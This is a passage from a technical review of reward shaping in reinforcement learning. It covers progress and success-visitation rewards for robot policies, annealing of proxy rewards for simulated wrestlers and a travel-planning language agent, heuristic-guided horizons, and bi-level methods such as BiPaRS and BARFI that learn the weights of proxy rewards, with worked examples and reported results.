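where T is the maximum number of actions. An episode contains at most T/5 groups, so the progress rewards can never total more than 1, the value of one success. A robot that hovers near the goal for the whole episode therefore earns less than one that finishes.

Even with the limit, a robot can earn more by finishing late. Suppose T = 500, so each group earns up to 0.01, and suppose success ends the episode. Without discounting, a robot whose progress rises steadily until it finishes after 40 groups earns about 0.2 for progress and 1 for success. If it instead waits at a progress of 0.9 and finishes at the last moment, it earns about 0.74 for progress and the same 1 for success. With discounting, each group of delay earns about 0.009 but reduces the value of success,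 so waiting is not worthwhile if γ is 0.99 per group or lower.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π₀, a general robot policy that takes images and instructions as input, on the LIBERO benchmark of simulated manipulation. They describe the results as "competitive or improved" compared with the success reward alone. On a physical arm they combined the rewards differently, giving each group of actions −1 + progress but dropping the −1 from the final group if the robot succeeded. Success rates, each measured over ten trials, rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Even with both tasks pooled, a difference this large would occur about one time in five if the two methods were equally good.

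The physical arm loses a little reward at every step it waits, but it can lose more by trying a new grasp. If a robot at a progress of 0.9 has 50 groups left, it loses 50 × 0.1 = 5 by waiting. If it backs off to try a new grasp and spends ten groups at a progress of 0.3, it loses 10 × 0.7 = 7. The robot then earns more by staying where it is, for the same reason that the block stayed against the wall.

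### Learning from which states led to success

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, don't need distances, videos or a pretrained progress model. They sort the agent's own episodes into successes and failures, and compare how often each state and action appears in the two groups. The agent trains on

success + λ · log(frequency in successes / frequency in failures),

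with the logarithm clipped to between −B and B. Actions more typical of successful episodes earn a bonus, and actions more typical of failures earn a penalty. In practice, a classifier estimates the ratio by learning to tell the two groups apart.

Tsao and colleagues prove that only successful policies are optimal under this scheme if actions have predictable results and the frequencies are exact counts for each time step. Suppose a failed episode shares at least one step with a successful one. After the last shared step, the agent could have copied the rest of the successful episode. Each later step of the failed episode earns the lowest possible proxy reward, −λB, because it never occurred in a success. The copied steps each earn at least that much, and succeeding adds 1. If the failed episode shares no steps with a successful one, all its steps earn the minimum, so any successful episode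 does better. Failing is therefore never optimal, however large λ is, although the proxy may still favour some successful routes over others.

If results are random, the argument fails because the agent may not be able to repeat a success. Suppose one action works 10% of the time but succeeded on its only trial, while another has succeeded in about half of many trials. The first earns the full bonus λB and the second earns almost none, so for λB above about 0.4 the agent prefers the worse action. More trials would correct the estimate.

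The experiments compared this method with the success reward alone, mostly by fine-tuning policies that could already do some of each task. On 16 LIBERO tasks, its agents learned faster and ended with success rates above 80%. On three kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, they reached about 90%, while agents with only the success reward did not improve. When used to fine-tune π₀ on four tasks, the method reached 90% in about half as many steps. On a physical arm, it exceeded 80% at moving an object, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. The success reward alone produced no improvement on the first two.

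The proof doesn't cover these experiments, because they used one classifier for all time steps and the physical arm isn't fully predictable. The robot could therefore keep earning a bonus for as long as it stayed just short of the goal. But if it hovers there until time runs out, the episode fails, and the classifier learns from such episodes to associate hovering with failure. The incentive to hover should therefore shrink as training continues, unlike the fixed rewards for holding a brick or staying at a progress of 0.9.

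## Simulated wrestlers and a travel-planning agent: fading the proxy out

A robot that earns a fixed reward for hovering near its goal keeps its incentive to hover no matter how long it trains. Annealing removes that incentive by lowering the proxy's weight to zero on a schedule. The agent learns with the proxy's guidance early in training, then finishes on the true reward alone.

### Learning to stand, then learning to win

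In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoid and four-legged bodies to play physical games against each other. In sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring. The true reward comes only at the end, when a win earns +1,000 and a loss or draw earns −1,000. Agents early in training rarely win by chance. In the penalty shoot-out game, for instance, a kicker that can't walk almost never gets the ball past the defender and into the goal.

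The agents therefore began with a dense proxy for basic movement. The sumo humanoid received +5 for every step it was upright and −5 for every step it was not, minus its distance from the centre of the ring and small penalties for effort and impacts. The reward at each step was

α · proxy + (1 − α) · true reward,

where the true reward was zero until the last step. The weight α fell linearly to zero over 500 iterations of training, or 1,000 in the shoot-out, with 409,600 steps of experience per iteration. The proxy was active for only about 10–15% of a typical run.

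The proxy's weight α falls steadily, but the agent's incentives can change late and abruptly. Suppose a humanoid is standing at the centre with 500 steps left. It can start a fight that ends at once, with an even chance of winning, or stand still until the match is drawn. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, the standing bonuses total 918 and the draw penalty is 82, while the fight is worth 0 on average. Standing still is better when 918α > 82(1 − α), that is, when α is above 0.082. If α starts at 1, an even fight becomes worthwhile only after about 459 of the 500 iterations.

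Bansal and colleagues report only one alternative schedule, which adds the proxy and the true reward together throughout training, with no annealing. In sumo and the shoot-out, the annealed agents clearly beat the others. The sumo agents that kept the proxy just stood up and moved towards the centre. In the shoot-out, the defender learned to stand but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. In the example above, a humanoid that received both rewards in full would need a 92% chance of winning before it was worth starting the fight. The experiment is good evidence for removing this proxy, but we can't tell from it whether 500 iterations was the right length or whether the annealing should have been linear.

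The agents kept the skills the proxy had taught them. In the weakest simulated wind tested, a sumo agent stayed standing for an average of 372 steps, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. Falling over loses a sumo match, so the true reward continued to reinforce balance after the standing bonus was gone.

### Partial credit for travel plans

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares four rewards on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a language model searches for flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions and then writes an itinerary. A plan succeeds only if it follows eight commonsense rules, such as never repeating a restaurant, and meets all the user's requirements, such as the budget.

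The agent receives all four rewards when it finishes the plan, so the dense reward is "dense" in that it gives partial credit rather than scoring each step.

- The dense reward adds the share of commonsense rules followed, the share of user requirements met, and 1 point each for following all the rules, meeting all the requirements and complete success.
- The semi-sparse reward keeps only the last three of these terms.
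- The success-only reward is 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise.
- The curriculum uses the dense reward for two passes through the training queries, the semi-sparse reward for two and the success-only reward for one.

Wu and colleagues used the same 1,000 training queries and the same training settings for every reward. Their models had 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and they first trained each one to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model. They tested the models on the 1,000 test queries in TravelPlanner and on seven sets of factual questions that require searching Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of successful travel plans and the average accuracy on the questions.

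| Training | 1.5B: plans | 1.5B: questions | 3B: plans | 3B: questions | 7B: plans | 7B: questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 6.9 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 30.7 | 19.7 | 41.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 31.6 | 62.8 | 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 25.6 | 48.2 | 34.2 | 58.9 | 42.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 | 21.8 | 46.6 | 31.6 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| Curriculum | 34.9 | 16.9 | 49.9 | 35.0 | 57.0 | 41.1 |

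On travel plans, the curriculum was best for the two smaller models and worst for the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance, while larger ones learn better from a simple dense reward. The differences are too small to support much of this. With 1,000 test queries, the gap between two similar models has a standard error of about 2 points, and the curriculum beat success-only training by only 1.1 points at 1.5B. At 7B, the dense reward beat the curriculum by 5.8 points, which is harder to attribute to the choice of test queries. But the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

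The pattern on the factual questions is no clearer. At 7B, the dense reward lowered accuracy by 5.2 points compared with imitation alone, a drop Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to TravelPlanner's format. But success-only training also lowered it by 3.2 points, so partial credit can't be the whole explanation. The curriculum gave the best accuracy at 3B and the worst of the four rewards at 1.5B.

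### The same curriculum with five runs per reward

Wu and colleagues took the idea of the curriculum from *Planner-R1* by Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who had found no significant benefit from it. Zhu and colleagues trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters for 500 steps, five times with each reward. The 8B model succeeded on 39.9% of test queries with the dense reward, 27.1% with the curriculum, 13.3% with the semi-sparse reward and 0% with the success-only reward. The 32B model scored highest with the curriculum, at 47.0%, but it scored between 42% and 45% with the other three rewards, and the differences were not significant.

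The two studies' smaller models probably differed most in where they started. Both studies used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several attempts at the same query and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight attempts at a query fail, success-only training learns nothing from them. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in M attempts as

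1 − (1 − ρ)ᴹ,

where ρ is the success rate. Wu and colleagues' 1.5B model succeeded 6.9% of the time after imitation, so up to 44% of its groups could contain a success. (The true share is lower if some queries are much harder than others.) Zhu and colleagues' 8B model had no imitation stage and started at 0%. In all five success-only runs, it never learned to deliver a valid plan.

That model was trained for 100 steps with a dense reward, then 300 with a semi-sparse reward and 100 with a reward for success only. It learned to deliver plans in the first stage and still did so 99.7% of the time at the end, but it hadn't learned to satisfy as many constraints as a model that received partial credit throughout. When Zhu and colleagues continued with the dense reward for 3,000 steps, the 8B model reached 56.4%, about the same as the 32B model's best result.

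The dense reward may do so well without annealing because a perfect plan scores highest under all four rewards. Zhu and colleagues point out that their weightings all have the same optimal policy. This holds for a model that can always succeed, but a weaker model may have to choose between an ambitious search and a safe plan. For example, the search might succeed 30% of the time and otherwise end in a format error, which scores 0, and the safe plan might always break one commonsense rule. Under Wu and colleagues' dense reward, the search averages 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, while the safe plan scores 7/8 + 1 + 1 = 2.875 even though it never succeeds. The dense reward therefore biases this model toward the safe plan, and annealing could remove that bias.

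### Deciding when to fade

The simplest schedules depend only on how long training has run. They include the wrestlers' linear fade, the decaying novelty bonus on Atari and the falling weight in PIES. Some change the reward in stages, as the travel curriculum does. In their survey of language-model training, Yang and colleagues list two more staged schedules. DELTA-Code first rewards a program for the share of tests it passes, then only for being correct. SRL first rewards each step for its similarity to an expert's, then rewards only the final outcome.

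A schedule based only on training time can fade the proxy before the agent has learned anything. *LaGEA* (2025) instead ties the proxy's weight to the agent's progress. It trains robot arms on a sparse task reward plus a dense signal from a vision-language model. The weight on the dense signal falls as a running average of the success rate rises, with an adjustment for recent progress towards the goal. The robot receives the dense signal only while the task reward is negative, which means it has not yet succeeded.

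This protects an agent that learns slowly, but not one that fails because of the proxy. On the five-step road, an agent that shuttles back and forth one step short of the goal never succeeds, so a proxy weight that depended only on the success rate would stay at its maximum and shuttling would remain optimal. A schedule based on training time would at least remove the proxy eventually.

Some proxies also start out unreliable, because the agent has to learn them from its own experience. In *From Connectivity to Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one from a directed graph of the states a simulated robot had visited. The edges record which states tend to follow which, so the graph can represent that falling into a chasm is easier than climbing out. A neural network trained on the graph predicts how easily the robot can get from one state to another. A high-level policy chooses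 a subgoal every ten steps and earns a bonus for subgoals that the network predicts are easy to reach. A low-level policy earns a similar bonus as it approaches them.

Early in training, the graph covers little of the environment and the network's predictions are poor. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply all the bonuses by a controller with four stages, followed by a final period at zero:

| Stage | Episodes | Multiplier |
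| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up | 0 to 2,000 | 0 |
| Activation | 2,000 to 4,000 | rises linearly from 0 to 1 |
| Full reward | 4,000 to 15,000 | 1 |
| Annealing | 15,000 to 17,000 | falls linearly from 1 to 0 |
| Final | 17,000 to 20,000 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues compared several schedules on Pusher, where a robot arm pushes an object to a target. Starting the multiplier at full strength slowed learning, and keeping it high late in training gave worse results than annealing it. The full schedule raised the success rate from 56% for the underlying algorithm to 77%, averaged over ten runs. They used the same switch points in every environment, and they report the comparison of schedules only for Pusher.

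Even in the final stage, only the high-level policy trains purely on the true reward. The low-level policy still receives a penalty for its straight-line distance from the subgoal, a proxy that the controller never adjusts.

### Shortening the horizon and then restoring it

An agent could also rely on the proxy for everything beyond the next few steps, then gradually learn to look further ahead for itself. In 2021, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that does this. It needs a heuristic, Φ, that guesses the value V* of each state under the best policy. This makes Φ a potential, but the method doesn't use it in a difference. The agent trains on the reward

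r + (1 − μ)γΦ(s′)

with a discount factor of μγ instead of γ. At μ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and trusts Φ for the rest. At μ = 1 the heuristic disappears and the original problem returns. In between, Φ makes up for the future rewards that the smaller discount factor leaves out. The intended schedule raises μ during training.

Potential-based shaping with Φ = V* also makes the best action identifiable by looking one step ahead, but the agent cannot detect this, so it still estimates distant consequences. Lowering the discount factor shortens how far ahead it looks, for example from about 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999 to about 20 at μ = 0.95.

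Cheng and colleagues show that the true return a policy π gives up splits exactly into two parts:

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = regret + bias.

Write Ṽ for values in the easier problem. Regret measures how far π is from solving that problem:

μ[Ṽ*(s₀) − Ṽ^π(s₀)] + (1 − μ)/(1 − γ) · E[Ṽ*(s) − Ṽ^π(s)],

where the average is over the states that π visits, with later ones counting for less. Bias measures what the agent loses because the easier problem is not the real one:

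V*(s₀) − Ṽ*(s₀) + γ(1 − μ)/(1 − γ) · E[Φ(s′) − Ṽ*(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows each visited state. Lowering μ makes regret easier to reduce with limited data, but allows a poor heuristic to do more damage. At μ = 1, the bias is zero for any heuristic. If Φ equals V*, the bias is zero for any μ.

Consider an agent one step from the goal with γ = 0.9, where arriving earns 1 and ends the episode. Suppose the heuristic wrongly rates every other state at 2. At μ = 0.5, each step that avoids the goal earns 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, and doing this forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.45) = 1.636. The agent therefore stays away. It has solved the easier problem perfectly, so its regret is zero, and its bias is

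1 − 1.636 + 4.5 × (2 − 1.636) = 1,

which is all the true return available. Arriving becomes the better choice only when μ exceeds 0.889.

The heuristic here is too optimistic. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if, in every state, the best action's reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state is at least Φ(s). The second term of the bias is then never positive. The heuristic in the example fails this test because a step between two states rated 2 is worth only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Low estimates are safer, but they can still mislead the agent if they are lowest along the best route.

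The heuristic's trend can matter more than its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues built a chain of ten cells in which the best policy always moves right. They took one heuristic from the values of a random policy and another from those of a short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less from the starting cell than the short-sighted one, but its values followed the same trend along the chain as V*. The agent found the best policy at μ = 0.5 with the random policy's heuristic, but with the short-sighted policy's heuristic it failed at μ = 0.5 and succeeded once μ reached 1.

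On a simulated arm that had to reach a point, with a reward of −1 per step until it arrived, an agent with heuristic guidance learned quickly, while agents using ordinary training or potential-based shaping struggled. Heuristic guidance also sped up learning on four tasks with dense rewards, although only slightly on one of them. These results are weaker evidence for restoring the horizon, because on two of the tasks the heuristic helped but the agent never trained on the original problem. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forwards, the best schedule kept μ near 0.95 throughout, and performance dropped when μ was above 0.98. In the reaching task, μ stayed at its starting value of 0.5.

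### How bias can outlast the proxy

Once the proxy's weight reaches zero, the policy that maximizes the training reward also maximizes the true reward. Fading the proxy out therefore removes its bias if the agent then trains long enough and explores enough to find that policy.

The agent's policy when the proxy disappears may be a bad starting point for learning from the true reward. If an agent has learned to shuttle back and forth one step short of the goal and almost never takes the last step by accident, nearly all its episodes score zero and it has almost nothing to learn from. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting* models how many attempts recovery takes. With equal weight on all prompts, each update raises the success rate ρ by an amount proportional to ρ(1 − ρ), and when successes are rare the agent needs about 1/ρ attempts to see one. Improvement per attempt is then proportional to ρ²(1 −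 ρ). An agent with a success rate of 0.1% when the proxy disappears therefore needs roughly ten times as many attempts to recover as one with a success rate of 1%.

An agent can also get stuck in a local optimum when true reward is plentiful. In Swimmer, another of their robot tasks, Cheng and colleagues brought μ back to 1 by the end of training, but they suspect the agent may have converged to a worse local optimum.

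Old value estimates can preserve the bias too. Suppose hovering near the goal earned 0.1 per step at γ = 0.99, so the agent learned that hovering was worth 10. If the proxy stops suddenly, hovering is worth 0 and reaching the goal is worth 1. But an algorithm that updates each state's estimate from the next state's estimate removes only 1% of the error with each update. Every hovering state needs about 230 updates before the agent values hovering less than reaching the goal.

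Stored rewards cause a similar problem in algorithms that reuse old experience. An agent that stores only the combined reward keeps learning from the proxy after its weight reaches zero. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by storing the true reward and recalculating the rest with the latest μ. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus may affect the final policy through stored experience and through the agent's earlier exploration. Their buffer holds 20,000 transitions, so the 3,000 episodes with the bonus at zero will replace its contents if each episode adds at least seven. The wrestlers and the travel planners avoid the problem because their algorithms learn mainly from fresh experience.

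If the proxy fades too early, the agent can instead lose a skill that the true reward doesn't yet reinforce. Forbes and colleagues saw this when they applied the PIES schedule to a novelty bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the agent got rapidly worse as the bonus faded. The wrestlers kept their balance because it already affected whether they won matches.

In the travel study, the curriculum and success-only training end with the same reward, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether the earlier rewards have a lasting effect. If annealing removed the proxy's influence completely, the two should give similar results after long enough training. The curriculum finished 1.1 points ahead at 1.5B, 3.3 ahead at 3B and 3.9 behind at 7B. The deficit at 7B could be bias left by the proxy, but it could also reflect too little training on the true reward, which the curriculum used for only a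 fifth of its training. Wu and colleagues also tested whichever saved version of each model did best on a validation set, so the curriculum's model may have been saved before the final stage. Separating these explanations would require much longer training after the fade and a proxy known to favour the wrong behaviour.

*RSPO* (2026) proposes giving the two rewards different roles instead of using them at different times. Its language-model agents explore under both the dense and the outcome reward, but the final objective depends only on the outcome reward. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, its success rate was 5.7% higher than GRPO's and 8.6% higher than PPO's.

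## Cart-pole with helpful and harmful hints: learning the proxy's weight

A schedule that depends only on training time fades out good and bad proxies alike. An algorithm could instead measure how the proxy affects the true return and set the weight accordingly. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, proposed BiPaRS (bi-level optimization of parameterized reward shaping) to do this. It can give every state and action its own weight, whereas the Lagrange multiplier in EIPO and HEPO sets one weight for the whole task.

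### Two levels of training

At the inner level, a policy trains on

r(s, a) + z(s, a) · h(s, a),

where z is a small neural network, with parameters φ, that outputs the proxy's weight. The outer level adjusts φ to raise J, the true return of the policy that the inner level produces. The proxy plays no part in the outer objective.

If training solved both levels exactly, there would be no proxy bias. z can always be set to zero everywhere, and solving the inner level then gives a policy with the highest true return. Any other z is optimal only if it leads to an equally good policy.

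*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires that, for each choice of weights, either the best policy is unique or all the best policies earn the same true return. The five-step road breaks this condition at a weight of 0.268, where the straight ride and the shuttle tie on blended return. Their true returns are 0.656 and 0, so that weight has no single score.

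### How a change in the weight reaches the true return

Training a policy to completion for every candidate z would be far too expensive. BiPaRS instead alternates between updating the policy on the blend and updating the weights. For the second step, it needs to know how the true return depends on φ. If θ′ stands for the policy's parameters after the latest update, the chain rule gives

dJ/dφ = (dJ/dθ′) · (dθ′/dφ).

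The factor dJ/dθ′ is the ordinary policy gradient for the true reward, which BiPaRS estimates by playing new episodes with the updated policy. The other factor comes from the update rule,

θ′ = θ + α Σᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ|sᵢ) · Q̃(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where α is the learning rate and Q̃ is the blended return that followed each sampled action. The simplest version treats the old parameters θ as fixed, so φ can affect θ′ only through Q̃. A proxy reward received t steps after an action contributes γᵗ · z · h to that action's Q̃. Differentiating gives

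dθ′/dφ = α Σᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ|sᵢ) · Σₜ γᵗ h(sₜ, aₜ) · dz(sₜ, aₜ)/dφ.

The product of the two factors is called a meta-gradient. It raises the weight on a positive proxy reward if reinforcing the actions that led to that reward would increase the true return, and lowers the weight if reinforcing them would decrease the true return.

Suppose an episode is a single choice between A and B. The true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, but the proxy reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. The policy has one parameter θ and chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). θ starts at 0, so the two choices are equally likely, and z starts at 1.

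At θ = 0, ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With α = 1, the average update gives

θ′ = 0.5 · 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−0.5) · z = 0.25 − 0.25z.

At z = 1 the two rewards cancel and the policy doesn't move. But dθ′/dz is −0.25, and the chance of choosing A rises by 0.25 per unit of θ′, so

dJ/dz = 0.25 × (−0.25) = −0.0625.

An outer step of size 4 therefore lowers z from 1 to 0.75. The next policy update moves θ to 0.0625, which raises the chance of choosing A to 51.6%. Further steps can take z below zero, which turns the bad hint into a penalty for the wrong choice.

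Hu and colleagues tested three ways of estimating how the weights affect the policy. In the table, n is the number of policy parameters, m is the number of parameters in the weight function, and N is the number of samples in an update.

| Method | Effect it measures | Cost grows with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit mapping | How the current policy responds to the weights, which it receives as extra inputs | m |
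| Meta-gradient | How the weights changed the latest policy update | N(n + m) |
| Incremental meta-gradient | How the weights affected every policy update so far | Nn³ |

Explicit mapping takes little computation, but it ignores how the weights change what the policy learns. The incremental version is the most complete but needs second derivatives, and for a simulated humanoid robot, Hu and colleagues had to shrink the policy network and drop the second-derivative term.

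### Good, bad and random hints

In Hu and colleagues' cart-pole task, an episode lasts up to 200 steps. The true reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise. They averaged 20 runs of PPO for each method, with the proxy's weight starting at 1.

The helpful hint gave the agent a reward of 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole leaned. When the agent could only push left or right with a fixed force, PPO without the hint levelled off at about 170 steps. Every method that used the hint, including the fixed blend, reached nearly 200, so learning the weight added little here. When the agent could also choose the force, all the methods did about equally well. The average weight there rose from 1 to 1.5 with the meta-gradient and to 1.8 with its incremental version.

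The harmful hint gave −0.1 for pushes that reduced the pole's angle. The fixed blend did badly throughout, as did Harutyunyan and colleagues' converted proxy. With a variable force, both meta-gradient versions of BiPaRS kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to PPO without a hint, while explicit mapping reached 130. With a fixed force, the meta-gradient versions did better than PPO without a hint. The learned weights were negative, which turned the penalties into rewards for the right pushes. Hu and colleagues then used these weights to train new policies, which learned much faster and ended up better than PPO's.

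Random hints between −1 and 1 were harder to correct. BiPaRS reached about 170 steps with a variable force and 150 with a fixed force. Both results beat the other methods that used the hints, but at least with a fixed force, BiPaRS did worse than training without hints.

A single learned weight did better than the weight function when the hint was entirely helpful or entirely harmful. Hu and colleagues therefore also tried a hint that was helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. The weight function did best in this test, because no single weight suits both sides.

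Hu and colleagues set the learning rate for the weights 50 times higher for the harmful and random hints than for the helpful one, so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. This gave BiPaRS an advantage that a designer might not have, because choosing the rate this way requires knowing whether a hint is good.

They also tested BiPaRS on five simulated robots, using a proxy that rewarded low joint torque. Keeping torque low conflicts with moving well, which the true reward measures. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the two meta-gradient versions earned far more true reward than the fixed blend, the converted proxy or a method based on a Lagrange multiplier. Their torque fell at first and then rose again, which suggests that the weights changed once low torque had begun to reduce the true reward.

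### Learning the whole reward

BiPaRS adjusts the weight on a supplied proxy, whereas earlier work used the same two levels to learn the reward itself. Bahrpeyma traces the idea to Sorg, Singh and Lewis, who in 2010 adjusted a reward's parameters by gradient ascent while the agent learned. They treated the designer's reward as something to optimize for an agent with limited abilities. For example, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead may earn more true return if its reward also reflects what lies further away. In 2018, Zheng, Oh and Singh derived a way to learn an intrinsic reward for policy-gradient agents, training it to increase the true return.

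Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, combined this approach with a supplied proxy. Their method, BARFI, trains the policy on

f(s, a) + w_r(s) · r(s, a) + w_h(s) · h(s, a).

The outer level learns the extra reward f, both weights, and the inner level's discount factor γ′. It maximizes J − cγ′, where c is a constant and J uses the task's own discount factor.

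The penalty on γ′ is needed because many learned rewards can lead to the same best policy, including one that ignores the proxy and leaves the agent with the original sparse reward. A small γ′ makes the policy optimize mostly for immediate reward, so the learned reward must quickly show which actions are good to keep J high. Penalizing sparsity wouldn't achieve this, because a reward of −1 at every step before the goal is dense but doesn't indicate which actions lead there. In most of the paper's experiments, γ′ fell as training progressed.

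#### Differentiating a finished policy

The meta-gradient in BiPaRS measures the effect of one policy update. Gupta and colleagues wanted the effect on the policy after training has converged. Let Δ be the average policy update, which is zero at convergence. If φ changes slightly and the policy converges again, Δ must still be zero, so

∂Δ/∂φ + (∂Δ/∂θ) · (dθ/dφ) = 0.

Solving for dθ/dφ gives the change in the finished policy without retracing the updates that produced it:

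dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ · ∂Δ/∂φ.

In the example with choices A and B, suppose each update also subtracts 0.1θ to keep θ small. At z = 1 the policy converges to θ = 0, where ∂Δ/∂θ = −0.1 and ∂Δ/∂z = −0.25. Then dθ/dz is −2.5 and dJ/dz is −0.625, ten times the one-update estimate.

Without the 0.1θ term, the method fails in this example. A fully trained policy would always choose A for z below 1 and always choose B for z above 1. Its true return would jump at z = 1 but stay flat on both sides, so there would be no slope to follow. The five-step road has the same problem on either side of its critical weight, 0.268. Gupta and colleagues suggest smoothing the jump by penalizing large policy parameters or rewarding randomness in the policy.

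They approximate the matrix inverse with a series, so time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of parameters. They make 15 policy updates between changes to the reward, starting each time from the previous policy, instead of waiting for convergence.

#### Results with misspecified proxies

The table gives the average true return. In cart-pole, the proxy rewarded the agent for either copying a good controller or doing the opposite. In Mountain Car, it rewarded either pushing in the direction of motion, which is a good strategy, or moving fast. The true reward in Mountain Car is 1 for reaching the top and 0 otherwise.

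| Task and proxy | BARFI | Fixed blend | Shaping baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole, copying the controller | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| Cart-pole, doing the opposite | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| Mountain Car, pushing with the motion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Mountain Car, moving fast | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases, and it lost little when the proxy was already good.

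Like the one in the HEPO experiments, the cart-pole shaping baseline used the proxy as an action-dependent potential without adding it back before comparing actions. This reversed the effect of the advice, so good advice discouraged the right action and the baseline succeeded only with bad advice.

This doesn't explain the failure with the speed proxy, which depends only on the state, but a result from Gupta and colleagues may. They prove that if a policy-gradient algorithm uses full returns, potential-based shaping doesn't change its average update and can make individual updates noisier. An agent that never reaches the top then has nothing to learn from on average, with or without the shaping.

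Another experiment used a small grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a proxy of 50 for entering a square in the middle. The agent trained on a fixed blend of the two rewards circled around the middle square. BARFI learned a negative weight there, and its agent reached the goal. In another grid, the proxy was misleading near the start and helpful near the goal, and BARFI reversed it only near the start.

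On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the proxy was a penalty for effort. Every method learned with the standard penalty, but only the two versions of BARFI made progress when the penalty was four times as large.

### A teacher that sets the weights

Another option is to treat choosing the weights as a reinforcement learning problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Training Wheels*, trained a "teacher" agent to choose the weights for a "student" agent that controls a robot. The teacher takes the recent history of weights, true rewards and proxy rewards as input, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each proxy. Its reward is the student's true reward. This method doesn't need a derivative of the student's learning process, but because the weights can't be negative, the teacher can only switch off a harmful proxy, not reverse it.

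The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Weights | Navigation in narrow spaces | Off-road driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed by experts | 80.3% | 34.4% |
| Random | 76.2% | 12.2% |
| Chosen by the teacher | 82.7% | 76.7% |

The gain in navigation is about as large as the variation between results, while the gain in driving is much larger. The experts' weights may have been poor for driving, so a better set of fixed weights might have achieved much of the gain. On a physical robot, the teacher's version succeeded in five of five trials and the experts' version in two of five. A difference this large would occur about one time in six if the two were equally good.

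### Language models

*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* applies two-level training to fine-tuning language models and lists learning a shaping reward as another use of the same mathematics.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) describes a two-level method for an 8-billion-parameter model, but its algorithm has no outer loop of this kind. The algorithm learns an extra score from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, freezes it, and adds 0.3 times that score to an ordinary reward model's score. It trains no policy while learning the extra score, so a policy's performance can't affect the score.

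Chu argues that the extra score leaves the best policy unchanged because the score is approximately a sum of differences in potential, one per token. With γ = 1, that sum is the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt. The finished response's potential depends on what the model wrote, so the score can change which response is best. Setting the finished response's potential to zero would fix this, but every response to a prompt would then get the same extra score, which GRPO would subtract out when it compares responses.

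Compared with GRPO alone, adding the extra score raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 84.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 44.5% to 53.4%. These gains suggest that the combined score was a better reward than the old one rather than a harmless addition to it.

### When true rewards are too few

The outer level learns from the same sparse true reward that made the proxy necessary. If the agent on the five-step road learns to shuttle, every episode earns a true return of zero. The estimate of dJ/dθ′ is then also zero, so the proxy's weight doesn't change, just as it wouldn't under a schedule tied to the success rate. The teacher in *Reward Training Wheels* tries different weights and might find a useful one by chance, but the true reward doesn't distinguish between them until the student succeeds.

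Cart-pole is a weak test of learning from sparse true rewards, because untrained policies drop the pole often and each fall gives a true reward of −1. The robot tasks in the BiPaRS experiments had dense true rewards. Mountain Car is a better test of BARFI, but with the speed proxy, even agents trained on the fixed blend of rewards reached the top 63% of the time, so they had many successes to learn from.

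One-update gradients also exclude delayed benefits. Suppose a robot succeeds 10% of the time with a clumsy grasp, and a proxy rewards a better one. While the robot learns the new grasp, its success rate falls to 5% for 100 updates before rising to 90%. The meta-gradient reflects only the initial fall, so it lowers the proxy's weight. Differentiating the finished policy doesn't depend on the next update, but it still measures only small changes around the policy that training found.

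A flexible weight function can also overfit. If only three episodes in a batch succeed, the outer level may raise the weights on proxy rewards that those episodes shared, even if those rewards had nothing to do with the success. BiPaRS reduces this risk by testing each updated policy on new episodes, but a few successes still give a noisy estimate. A single weight is less prone to overfitting, which may be one reason it did better on cart-pole when the hint was uniformly good or bad.

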